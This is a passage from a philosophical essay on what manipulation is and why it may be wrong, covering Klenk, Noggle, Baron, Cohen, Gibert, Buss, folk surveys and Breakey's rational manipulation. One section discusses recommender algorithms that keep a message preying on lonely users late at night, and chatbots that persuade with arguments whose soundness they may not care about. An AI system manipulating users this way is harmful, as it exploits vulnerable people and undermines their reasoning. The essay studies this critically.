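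Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Liars do care about the truth, because they want to keep people from it. Noggle's manipulator is like the liar in wanting the target to go wrong, while Klenk's is like the bullshitter and may not care whether the target goes wrong.

This view deals well with the sister who won't stop arguing. She sends her brother arguments because they show him reasons, so she pesters him but doesn't manipulate him. The robber is a harder case. Klenk says that people who coerce others care a lot about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. But Mark's threat to hurt himself unless Carola eats her lunch works the same way, and Klenk counts Mark as a manipulator. Klenk could say that Mark doesn't care about reasons for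 their own sake, but neither does the robber. Klenk therefore seems to need another way to distinguish manipulation from coercion, such as how reasonable it would be to refuse.

His account also covers a lot of ordinary behaviour. Parents often just want a small child to put her shoes on, and will use whatever works. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but thinks it is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion, which happens more often as the child grows up and becomes better able to respond to reasons.

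### A politician with good arguments

Klenk gives the example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her.

Suppose her staff tested two speeches. One explains, accurately, that farm fertiliser is killing the fish in a local river. The other blames a factory that has nothing to do with it. The accurate speech does slightly better with voters, so she gives that one. Her listeners come to believe something true on good evidence, and vote for a policy they have good reason to support.

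On Noggle's definition she has not manipulated them, because she wasn't trying to lead them astray. The speech also seems to meet all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion. Yet Gorin and Klenk would both say that she manipulated them, because she would have given the other speech if it had tested better. If they are right, the same speech can be both rational persuasion and manipulation, so we can't define manipulation as influence that excludes rational persuasion.

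The voters have no complaint about what they now believe. They could say that they were lucky, since slightly different test results would have left them blaming the factory. But an honest environmentalist could have given the same speech, word for word, with the same effect. It is natural to think that the politician did the same thing to the voters as the environmentalist would have, and that we simply think less of the politician.

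That seems right about a single speech whose argument voters can check for themselves, but it is less convincing about a whole campaign. Voters hear dozens of claims and cannot check most of them, so they rely on speakers to leave out false ones. The politician invites that reliance but makes no effort to leave them out.

The only indifference Klenk mentions in describing the politician is her indifference to the environment, but that isn't the kind that matters. Klenk himself says that a marketer can put up a poster about a medicine's real benefits without caring about the aims of everyone who walks past. A politician who doesn't care about the environment, but would refuse to give a speech she knew to be misleading, is not careless about reasons.

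Klenk's test for this kind of carelessness needs a small change. He asks whether the persuader would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. If the voters are very good at spotting bad arguments, even the careless politician passes, because she would have avoided the speech about the factory if it had not revealed reasons, since it would then have lost her votes. We should instead ask what she would have done if the bad argument had worked just as well. Gorin's example of discovering a flaw in one's own argument is almost exactly this case, because the listener is already convinced.

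### Manipulating without knowing it

In a 2014 paper, Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. The manipulator may not even be aware of this aim.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who thinks her relatives give her too little attention and sends them extravagant presents. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but Manne thinks she is still manipulating them. Manne goes further with Neal, a character in a short story by David Foster Wallace, who tries hard not to manipulate people and can't help doing it.

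Another aunt might send equally lavish presents out of affection, and her relatives might also feel guilty. She would not be manipulating them, so the difference must lie in why the two women send presents. Manne thinks Joan must have some motive for influencing her relatives, even if it is unconscious. Pepp and colleagues, in another chapter of the collection on online manipulation, suggest that Joan sends presents partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty. If Joan's relatives were immune to guilt, she would probably lose interest in sending presents, whereas the affectionate aunt would continue.

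Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan is a manipulator. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that young children sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated intentions, and that manipulation has become a habit for some adults. It would be surprising if none of them could manipulate anyone.

Noggle would object that Joan cannot easily tell she is breaking a rule. But we blame drivers who fail to check their mirrors, even when they don't notice the lapse. Joan could find out what she is doing if she asked herself why she was so disappointed when a present brought only a cheerful thank-you note.

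### Systems that keep whatever works

If manipulation depends on the persuader's attitude, it is unclear whether persuaders that may not have attitudes can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform, and keeps the ones that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the platform. Suppose the message "Your friends are talking about you" brings lonely users back late at night, so the algorithm sends it to them more often. We would call this manipulation if a person had chosen the message for that purpose. But nobody chose it, and philosophers have not settled whether machines can have intentions.

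One response is that manipulation requires no intention. Allen Wood, for example, thinks that capitalism and the institution of advertising can manipulate people even when no individual does. Pepp and colleagues point out that if only the effect matters, it becomes too easy to manipulate someone. Suppose Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels a surge of fear and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it has not manipulated her.

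They therefore add that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it exists or occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. The mud would be there whether or not it frightened people, but the algorithm sends the message because it brings them back. Pepp and colleagues lean towards this answer partly because a regulator can more easily find out what a system does, and why, than what anyone intended.

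The condition may still be too broad. Some orchids look like female wasps because male wasps that try to mate with the flowers spread their pollen. The resemblance exists because of its effect on the wasps, but many people would say the orchid manipulates them only figuratively. Pepp and colleagues offer the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so they also need an account of which influences are bad in the relevant way, which revives the earlier disputes about bypassing reason and making people go wrong.

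Someone who thinks manipulation is a moral vice might say instead that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Nyholm compares this claim with the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. We could still call the message harmful and ask the company to stop sending it. But on this view, a company whose staff would be ashamed to prey on lonely people could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting an algorithm find ways to do it.

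A compromise is to say that algorithms manipulate people in a looser sense, just as a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. The Stanford entry associates this answer with Pepp and colleagues, although they present it as one of three options and prefer the view that manipulation needs no intention. They suggest that speaking this way could be useful because it prompts us to ask who is responsible for the harm and how to prevent it. Nyholm says that technologies can treat people in "manipulation-like" ways, much as a robot's face can express something like an emotion without the robot feeling anything. He adds that people and machines can manipulate as a team. In the case of the late-night message, the company wants people to stay on the platform, its engineers build and monitor the system, and the algorithm carries out most of the manipulation.

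The looser sense is less helpful to anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong because of the persuader's attitude. If the algorithm's influence resembles manipulation in every respect except attitude, then on this view it lacks what makes manipulation wrong. It may still do harm, in which case we should object to the harm.

Klenk's account allows a different answer, that carelessness is enough for manipulation. An algorithm that chooses messages by how many people they bring back does so regardless of whether those people have a reason to come back. But Pepp and colleagues observe that even a rock can lack concern for people, and that this lack is a failing only in something that ought to have concern. This is a serious problem for calling the algorithm itself careless.

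Designers, however, should care about the people who use their products. Engineers who tell a system to maximise the time people spend on a platform, and never look at how it does so, fit Baron's description closely, because they want people to do something and are reckless about the means. Tracing the manipulation to the engineers also explains why a company cannot escape blame by letting an algorithm choose the methods.

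But sometimes the designers may have taken reasonable care. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that manipulation on social media often emerges from interactions between many users and the algorithms that rank posts. The algorithms amplify users' existing interests and prejudices, users respond to what they see, and the result can be something that nobody planned or controls. Cappuccio and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to anticipate everything that could go wrong. If the engineers tested their system thoroughly and it still produced the late-night message, they were not careless, at least until they learned about the message and decided to keep it.

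The lonely users may not care much about this distinction. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that we can ask whether someone has been manipulated without first asking whether anyone, or anything, is a manipulator. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came to suspect his wife would still be wrong. But if Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, he would have been mistaken but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can be the source of the injustice.

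This separates the affected person's complaint from the question of whom to blame, which is useful when nobody intended the result. But much depends on the phrase "in the right way". An innocent man who despairs in prison does so because of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated him into it.

Conversational AI, which can measurably change people's minds, raises the problem of the politician again. A chatbot trained to persuade may give accurate arguments whenever those work best. We may not be able to tell whether it cares about anything, but we can test how it behaves. For example, we could let it convince someone with an argument, show it that the argument is unsound, and see whether it tells the person. Klenk thinks his account suits such tests because it depends partly on which method a persuader would have chosen in other circumstances. A chatbot that reliably corrected itself would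 do what Gorin expects of an honest persuader, whether or not it had intentions.

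## The view that manipulation is ordinary and not wrong in itself

Some philosophers think most manipulation isn't wrong at all, so the views discussed so far are mistaken to look for what is wrong with it, whether in what it does to the target or in the persuader's attitude. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives examples from an ordinary morning. You wake to an alarm clock that you set ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains a white pigment whose only purpose is to make you feel that it cleans well. Your small daughter won't change out of her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she is truly a grown-up. You text a colleague that you will be late, and exaggerate the reason so that she won't feel slighted. On the stairs you give your grouchy landlord a big smile, because you need to stay on his good side.

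Shlomo Cohen counts all of this as manipulation. Anyone who agrees must either conclude that decent people routinely do wrong or give up the idea that manipulation is wrong in itself. One could deny that the smile is manipulation, but that requires a definition that excludes it, and every definition proposed so far faces counterexamples.

### Do manipulated people still choose?

Sarah Buss challenges the most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong, that it undermines autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, her first argument is that manipulators leave the target able to choose, and usually depend on that ability. Jones, the sceptic who quoted Scripture, could win only if religious voters thought about what he said and decided to support him. On Buss's view, they governed themselves as much as other voters do, although Jones gave them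 bad information. If a newspaper had mistakenly printed that Jones was devout, they would have voted the same way, and few people would say that the misprint had undermined their autonomy.

One reply is that autonomy involves more than the ability to choose. Suppose a voter wants a president who shares her faith, and she is mistaken about Jones's faith. Her mistake leaves that value and her ability to reason intact, but it prevents her from achieving her aim. This is plausibly a loss of autonomy of some kind, and one can say the same about pressure that falls short of coercion.

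This reply implies that the misprint also reduces the voter's autonomy. That is less of a problem than it seems, because Jones and the misprint might reduce her autonomy equally even though only Jones wronged her. Similarly, a broken leg makes it equally hard to walk whether you slipped or someone pushed you, but someone is to blame only if you were pushed. The case of Carlos is a bigger problem for the reply. He gave his boss, Lucinda, sincere praise because he wanted her to like him. She acquired no false belief and was under no pressure, so if Carlos wronged her, a loss of autonomy can't easily explain why.

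Raz's theory suggests a different reply, since he thinks autonomy also requires independence from the will of others. Jones's voters lack that independence, while voters misled by a misprint still have it. This distinction fits how people feel when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Buss could ask why governing oneself should require this independence, since both groups of voters reason equally well from equally bad information.

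### Courtship

Buss's second argument rejects the claim that manipulation violates autonomy because no self-governing person would agree to it. She points out that people manipulate and deceive one another all the time, often harmlessly and sometimes to good effect. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and perhaps have to cultivate, by behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. Someone on a third date might laugh at a weak joke, choose a restaurant for its candlelight, and wait a day before answering a message. Few of us would prefer a suitor who avoided all such behaviour and relied on a balanced account of their merits.

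Defenders of autonomy can agree that these cases are not wrongful manipulation. If autonomous people would consent to the candlelight, it does not violate their autonomy, and the autonomy view correctly implies that it is innocent. This reply works best when people know roughly what to expect, as poker players know that their opponents will bluff. But defenders need a way to determine what an autonomous person would accept without just consulting their own sense of which manipulation is innocent.

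Some seduction seems far from innocent. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* opens with a scene from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries meets a waitress who at first shows no interest in him. He asks her questions that remind her of feeling attracted to someone, links those feelings to particular gestures, touches and objects, and then uses these to bring the feelings back. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave appeals to autonomy to argue that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances. Jeffries's technique may not work as well as he thinks, but trying it on the waitress seems wrong even if it fails.

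Buss can still object to Jeffries on other grounds, because she claims only that our obligation not to manipulate people, when we have one, "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Patricia Greenspan suggests one. She thinks autonomy limits what people may do in small-scale personal relationships but is not such a central concern there, and that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship. People on a date have more or less agreed to try to charm each other, whereas the waitress has agreed only to serve food. This explains the difference between the two cases well, although a defender of autonomy could say that the terms matter because people chose them.

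### A matter of degree

If candlelight and Jeffries's technique are both manipulation, it may be unclear what the word means. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no definition could capture it. Manipulation is connected with many features, including deception, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, playing on non-rational impulses and interfering with deliberation, but none of these is necessary or sufficient. Nagging involves pressure and hardly any shrewdness, while Iago is shrewd and deceptive but applies no pressure. If Ackerman is right, we should expect counterexamples to any definition that relies on one feature, because some manipulation will lack that feature.

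A list like this does not explain why these features belong together. Cohen agrees with Ackerman that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, but he thinks a single metaphor unites the cases. On his view, when we see an influence as manipulation, we see it as operating a person like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification". The word "manipulation" comes from the Latin for "hand", and its first recorded use in English for psychological control dates only from 1828.

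On Cohen's theory, several features make the metaphor more apt. The persuader may intend to influence someone in this mechanical way, get into their head, or exploit their psychological vulnerabilities. The influence may be hard to see through, have effects the target doesn't want, or differ from what people would expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so influence ranges continuously from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent.

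A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview influences the interviewer without giving reasons, but everyone expects it, and Cohen says we would normally call this "dressing appropriately". Suppose another candidate finds out that the interviewer's late brother was a keen rower, and wears a rowing club's tie although he has never rowed. He exploits a vulnerability, hides what he is doing and does something nobody would expect, so it is much more natural to say that he is pushing the interviewer's buttons. Cohen's theory doesn't specify an exact point between the suit and the tie where manipulation begins, and he thinks there isn't one.

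Kant also thought that orators move people like machines, and he meant it as a condemnation, but *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen's later chapter in the same book, argues that we can manipulate people without disrespecting them. Treating someone as rational can involve some soft power, and respect does not always require treating people as rational, for example when we play with them. The race to get dressed is a game as well as a trick, and a lecture on punctuality would not show the daughter more respect. Cohen adds that politeness and privacy often depend on manipulation. A host who notices that a guest doesn't want to discuss his divorce might steer the conversation to football so smoothly that nobody realises. Explaining why she was changing the subject would defeat the purpose.

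Cohen concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems bad because we think of the most extreme examples. For him, manipulation includes even calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. The Stanford entry objects that a morally neutral definition may suit some scientific purposes but doesn't capture what we usually mean by "manipulation", since we typically use the word partly to criticise. If Cohen prefers the wider meaning, he still has to explain why some manipulation, such as Iago's, is wrong.

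It is also unclear how much follows from manipulation making social life easier. White lies do too, yet many people think there is always a reason not to lie, even when kindness outweighs it. So we should ask whether there is any reason against the mild cases on Cohen's list. It is hard to think of one against racing the daughter. The text message gives the colleague a false account of why she is waiting, which is a reason not to send it. But we could object to that exaggeration without deciding whether the message was manipulative.

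### Wrong for some other reason

Sophie Gibert defends a general version of this idea, which she calls the Reductive View. She thinks manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it is because it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. Her opponents mostly say it is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning, so she looks for cases where someone makes another person's reasoning worse without wronging them.

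*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes several of Gibert's examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices will make him willing to pay more for a sweater. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take bad risks. A negotiator flatters the man across the table. Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong. But she thinks it would be wrong for the negotiator to bring up sensitive information about the man to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Flattery and shame both cloud his judgement, so we need another explanation of the difference, and the obvious one is that the second tactic violates his privacy.

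On the Reductive View, every case of wrongful manipulation must violate such a right. Suppose Molly and Sue are friends who both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert adds this right without a general theory of which rights we have. He also thinks it would be very hard to show that we have a right against being misled but none against being manipulated.

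The task is harder when the manipulator misleads nobody. Suppose Mike really was sick with worry when he made his daughter Janice feel so guilty that she cancelled her holiday in Brazil. He did not lie to her, threaten her or take her money. Gibert could say that Janice has a right to plan her holidays without that kind of interference, but she would then have to define the kind without mentioning manipulation. Noggle observed in 1996 that people who seldom violate anyone's rights to life, liberty or property still often manipulate their friends and families. If so, Gibert will need less familiar rights to explain these wrongs.

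Gibert hopes that her view will let us set aside the dispute about what manipulation is. Cass Sunstein similarly thinks a rough definition is enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes. But Parmer points out that we may need to know what manipulation is to say whether we have a right against it. He also argues that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that on Gibert's view they are always mistaken about what makes the act wrong. Gibert therefore needs to explain why this mistake is so common.

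Parmer doubts that her examples are as innocent as she thinks. American football has penalties for unsportsmanlike conduct, judges in the United States can exclude evidence that might mislead a jury, and some writers on negotiation condemn bluffing. He also thinks we can explain why some manipulation is permissible without giving up the idea that manipulation is normally wrong. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out because both have agreed to box, and nobody infers that knocking people out is normally fine. Similarly, people who enter a negotiation may give up their right not to be manipulated but keep their right to privacy, just as I can let you into my house without letting you break down my door.

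Parmer's reply is convincing about basketball players, who know that opponents taunt each other. He says he would reply the same way about the customer, but there it is less convincing. The customer came in for a sweater and may never have heard that seeing a high price first affects what people will pay, so he did not knowingly enter a contest. Either the saleswoman does him a small wrong, or Gibert is right that making someone's reasoning worse isn't enough to wrong them. The first seems at least as plausible, because many customers would be annoyed to learn why she had started with the suits.

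### What the interrogator owes

Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured bomber into revealing where the bomb is. An absolute ban on manipulation would forbid this, and the Stanford entry calls such a ban as unappealing as Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the bomber still has a complaint even though the interrogator was right to manipulate him, like someone whose friend broke a promise to them to save a life. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, the bomber may have given up any right not to be manipulated when he planted the bomb, in which case he has no complaint.

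We can test the pro tanto and prima facie views by asking whether the interrogator should apologise afterwards. The friend who broke the promise should apologise, even though breaking it was right. An apology to the bomber would be absurd, which suggests that the prima facie view is correct in this case. Gibert draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case, in which a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She says the negotiator owes him no apology, and infers that the manipulation was not wrong in any respect. Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, but locking people up is still wrong in normal circumstances.

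Suppose the bomber won't talk, and the interrogator instead gets the location from the bomber's innocent sister by playing on her grief for their mother. Saving lives may justify this too, but she has done nothing to give up her rights, and he seems to owe her at least an apology. The pro tanto view therefore fits her case better, though the prima facie view fits the bomber's, which supports Marcia Baron's combination of the two.

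Gibert and Cohen can also explain why it is permissible to manipulate a bomber, so none of this yet counts against them. Their views differ from the others in cases where little is at stake. Suppose the interrogator flatters a witness into giving her statement quickly, only because he wants to go home early. Nothing cancels or outweighs the presumption against manipulation, so Baron's view implies that he did something slightly wrong. Gibert would say he did nothing wrong unless he infringed one of the witness's other rights. Cohen could say that mild flattery is the sort of manipulation that makes dealing with strangers easier.

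### What ordinary people count as manipulation

Many of these arguments rely on what we would naturally call manipulation. Joel Rudinow wrote that everyone he met knew at once what he meant by the word and had examples ready. In a 2018 study that Magda Osman describes in Medical Xpress (2023), people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States gave examples of psychological manipulation. About 45% of the examples involved marketing and advertising, especially subliminal advertising, 19% involved research, such as the use of placebos, 7% political campaigns, and 4% each social media and hypnotherapy. The answers were similar across age, gender, religiosity and political affiliation.

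Osman also asked new participants, 198 in one experiment and 100 in another, to rate how far each of a selection of examples influenced behaviour through the unconscious, and how far the behaviour was still free and under conscious control. According to Queen Mary University of London's *People think marketing and political campaigns use psychology to influence their behaviours*, participants thought that advertisers and politicians tried to manipulate them through the unconscious, but that they themselves still chose freely what to buy and how to vote. They thought they had less control over the effects of hypnotherapy and placebos.

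Later studies asked about people's own experiences. In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities described a time they suspected someone had manipulated them outside their awareness. Marketing was again the most common context, at 45%, followed by research and the media at 11% each, politics at 3% and therapy at 2%. In every context, participants believed they had kept some free choice. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* describes three studies, with 222, 377 and 283 participants. People suspected manipulation most in research and therapy when they thought about it in general, but most in the media and marketing when they thought about their own lives.

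These results suggest that most people agree with Buss that someone can be manipulated and still choose. They are weaker evidence about what manipulation is, because participants in the later studies answered a question specifically about influence outside people's awareness. Someone answering that question is unlikely to mention a nagging teenager, even if they think nagging is manipulative.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, studied both open and hidden influence. They had 164 people in Britain rate 42 conversational techniques by how hidden, effective and harmful each one was, how much choice it left, and how persuasive, manipulative or coercive they found it. Muir and colleagues expected people to see hidden techniques as manipulative or coercive and open ones as persuasive. Instead, participants rated the persuasive techniques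 as hidden and fairly harmless, and the manipulative and coercive ones as open and harmful. People's ratings varied considerably, and some techniques fitted both groups.

This counts against the view that people use the word "manipulation" to mean hidden influence. However, the participants knew which technique they were rating, and a trick may be easier to spot on a questionnaire than in conversation. The results only partly support Cohen. He would expect disagreement and overlap if manipulation has no sharp boundaries, but the participants seem to have associated the word with harm, which does not fit his view that manipulation isn't typically bad.

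Surveys are evidence of what people mean by "manipulation", so a philosopher whose definition leaves out guilt trips should explain why others include them, or admit to using the word in a special sense. But surveys can't settle whether the saleswoman wronged her customer. Even if every shopper in the country agreed that showing him the suits first was not manipulation, he would still have spent more on his sweater for a bad reason, and might have a legitimate complaint. Surveys also can't establish whether manipulated people choose freely, because someone influenced by an advertisement without noticing the influence would still believe the choice was entirely their own.

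## Whether true reasons can manipulate

The saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first gives him no reason to spend more on a sweater. If she had instead told him, truthfully, that the sweater was warm and would last for years, she would have been using rational persuasion, which works only by giving people reasons they recognise. Many philosophers treat rational persuasion as the respectful alternative to manipulation, but Mitchell and Douglas think this is too simple. A persuader who gives only true and relevant reasons still decides when to give them, how hard to press them and which ones to leave out.

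### Good arguments at the wrong time

The best-known case comes from George Tsai's 2014 article "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism", which Galley (2026) discusses at length in *The Ethics of Persuasion*. Claire has offers from several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and doubts that she will consider everything she should. She has another month to decide, but he sits her down that evening with income statistics, placement data, labour-market forecasts and testimonials about how women fare in each profession. He is open about what he wants, and nothing Claire could say would change his mind.

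Tsai thinks Peter treats Claire paternalistically, even if his reasons are good. He gives three jointly sufficient conditions for rational persuasion to be paternalistic: the persuader distrusts the target's ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good, conveys this distrust directly or indirectly, and intrudes on her deliberation so that she can't engage with the reasons independently. By coming to Claire on the first evening, Peter implies that she would not have found the statistics herself, or would not have known what to make of them.

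Claire can still choose philosophy, so it may be unclear what she has lost. Tsai answers, in a passage McKenna quotes, that the person who gives reasons exerts a different kind of pressure from the reasons themselves. Left alone, Claire would have thought about the two careers. Now she also has to think about what her father wants and how he will react if she ignores him. Without his intervention, she might have reached the same decision a week later from the same statistics, and it would have been more fully her own.

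McKenna describes a similar case in medicine. Craig has a chronic condition, and his doctor, a strong advocate of assistive technology, explains at length why he should start using a particular device. The arguments are good, but the doctor doesn't have the condition himself, so he can say little about how inconvenient the device is or how it would fit into Craig's life. He also controls which treatments Craig can get. McKenna concludes that by pressing the arguments on Craig, the doctor disrespects his autonomy much as Peter disrespects Claire's, even though it would be rational for Craig to take the advice.

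Craig has a weaker complaint than Claire, though, because he was already discussing treatment with his doctor, and a doctor who kept quiet about a useful device would have failed him. The doctor's mistake was talking at such length about the advantages without finding out what Craig thought of the drawbacks.

### Rude, paternalistic or manipulative?

Even if Peter wrongs Claire, he may not be manipulating her. He hides nothing from her, and he believes his evidence is sound. Noggle's definition requires a manipulator to try to lead someone into a mistake, but Peter thinks he is saving Claire from one. Baron could say that he goes too far, like the sister who keeps sending her brother arguments for having children. But "overbearing" describes both of them better than "manipulative."

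Some philosophers would not even call Peter paternalistic. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill ruled out compelling people to act in their own interest, but allowed reasoning with them, persuading them and entreating them. This suggests that paternalism consists in influencing people by less than fully rational means. If so, Peter is not paternalistic, because he is only arguing with his daughter.

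In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit. Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. The details give this some support, since Peter won't listen to Claire's side and part of his influence comes from being her father. If she gives in because she dreads disappointing him, his statistics did not persuade her.

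This reply works less well if the statistics do persuade her. Peter then meets all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion, which don't require a persuader to be patient or to listen. We could add patience and listening as requirements for ideal rational persuasion. But if we add a requirement whenever someone finds a disrespectful way of giving reasons, "rational persuasion is always respectful" becomes true by definition, like Quintilian's claim that every orator is a good man. It seems better to accept that a person can give good reasons disrespectfully, and that doing so isn't always manipulation.

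Galley defends rational persuasion by arguing that Tsai's three conditions are matters of degree. Anyone who tries to change another person's mind must distrust that person's reasoning a little, or there would be no point in trying. Suppose Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed one article about legal careers, and had mentioned it, said the decision was hers, and listened to her reply. He would have met Tsai's conditions slightly and done nothing wrong. Galley therefore attributes the wrong in what Peter actually did to the amount of evidence, the timing, his air of certainty and his refusal to be persuaded, and denies that any of these is essential to giving reasons.

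Galley also argues that withholding reasons can be paternalistic. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a waitress. She is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has his arguments ready for the lecture, but he decides that Rebecca is incapable of weighing them and says nothing. Galley thinks this treats her as something to manage instead of someone to reason with. It would be different if David had kept quiet because he was tired or just wanted to drink his coffee.

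If Galley is right, keeping our reasons to ourselves doesn't guarantee that we respect people, so we still need to know when to speak. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but thinks it is wrong when and because it goes against that person's will. This explains why it matters whether the person has asked for advice. If Claire had begged her father for every statistic he could find, his presentation that evening would have been a favour. Harter's view is less helpful in Rebecca's case, because she has neither invited David's arguments nor told him to keep them to himself.

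### Leaving out a true fact

Peter buries Claire in evidence, but a persuader can also withhold some. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives the example of Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about foetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she deliberately doesn't mention those facts. Everything she tells Bob is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

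Breakey calls this rational manipulation. He defines it by five conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. A aims to persuade B of some thesis.
2. A believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. A knows of some true information that B might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. A deliberately chooses not to mention it, out of concern that it could mislead B into rejecting the thesis.
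5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to leave it out in this way.

Breakey means the conditions to be fairly narrow. Anna doesn't manipulate Bob if she omits the facts only because she wants a focused discussion and considers them a distraction, since she isn't trying to win by controlling what he knows. She also doesn't manipulate him if she gives her best arguments first and runs out of time, or if she omits something she knows he already knows. But she still manipulates him if she puts the facts in the small print so that he will overlook them.

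Breakey has three objections to what Anna does, all of which appeal to autonomy.

Bob has not consented to Anna's selection of evidence. He agreed to a discussion, and presumably wants to make up his mind on all the evidence he would consider relevant. Anna can't ask him to agree to her selection, because it would stop working if she told him about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test".

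Anna also disrespects Bob's epistemic autonomy. She expects him to reason badly about the facts, and instead of arguing with him about what they show, she does that part of his reasoning for him without his knowledge. Bob's new belief is also fragile, since he may give it up, and stop trusting Anna, when he comes across the facts elsewhere. If she is right that he would have misunderstood them, he has lost a chance to find out why.

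The last objection concerns personal autonomy. Even if Anna reasons much better than Bob, that doesn't entitle her to run his life. What people do depends on what they believe, so by secretly shaping Bob's beliefs she also shapes his choices. Deciding what to learn, and from whom, is itself an important part of running one's own life.

Breakey rejects the objection that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked for more information, arguing that Bob doesn't know what he is missing. Persuaders usually present themselves as well informed and frank because this makes them more convincing, so Bob has no reason to think he has heard only part of the story. The victim of a lie could often have checked the facts too, but that doesn't excuse the liar.

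Anna might also say that it is important for Bob to believe the truth about abortion. Breakey accepts that this kind of justification could succeed in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but not in everyday life. He adds that people tend to overrate their own rationality. Everyone who hides inconvenient facts for this reason is confident, as Anna is, that the facts are irrelevant, and some of them must be wrong.

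### When everyone expects one side of the story

Breakey's fifth condition exempts a lot of ordinary argument. Courts tell jurors that they may not hear some evidence, such as evidence of a defendant's past misconduct, so jurors know that lawyers may be leaving things out. People expect salespeople to recommend their own products and politicians to argue for one side. In an openly hostile quarrel, neither person expects help from the other. A scientist's audience can't reasonably expect her to bring up conspiracy theories. In all these cases, listeners can allow for the omission or look for the other side elsewhere.

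Sometimes expectations conflict. Patients may expect a doctor to talk only about medical science, but the doctor also has to obtain informed consent, which suggests mentioning anything the patient would consider relevant. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect them to be franker with you than with other customers. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in these cases because the target lacks a *compelling* reason to expect omissions, even if the friend considers the sales role obvious.

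We can test the five conditions on the historian who praises a favourite statesman and leaves out one fact against him. Suppose the statesman once took a small bribe. The historian thinks this matters very little beside forty years of honest service, and omits it because readers would make too much of it. The omission satisfies the first four conditions. If readers take the book for a balanced biography, it also satisfies the fifth, and the historian has manipulated them. A speech at the unveiling of the statesman's statue would be different, because nobody there expects to hear about bribes.

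Suppose the historian omits the bribe because he thinks it is strong evidence that the statesman was corrupt. He no longer fears that it would mislead anyone, so the fourth condition fails, and probably the second does too. He is therefore not guilty of rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, though he has behaved worse. Breakey allows for this, because he doesn't claim that failing one of his conditions makes an argument permissible. He means his definition to pick out the most innocent-looking way of misusing true reasons.

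Noggle's definition implies the opposite in both cases. The historian who hides strong evidence manipulates his readers, because he is trying to give them a belief he considers faulty. The sincere historian doesn't, because he wants them to believe something he thinks is true and to ignore a fact he thinks deserves little attention. Breakey's verdict on the sincere historian seems closer to how readers would react. Most of them would feel cheated if they learned of the bribe elsewhere, even if they then agreed it was trivial.

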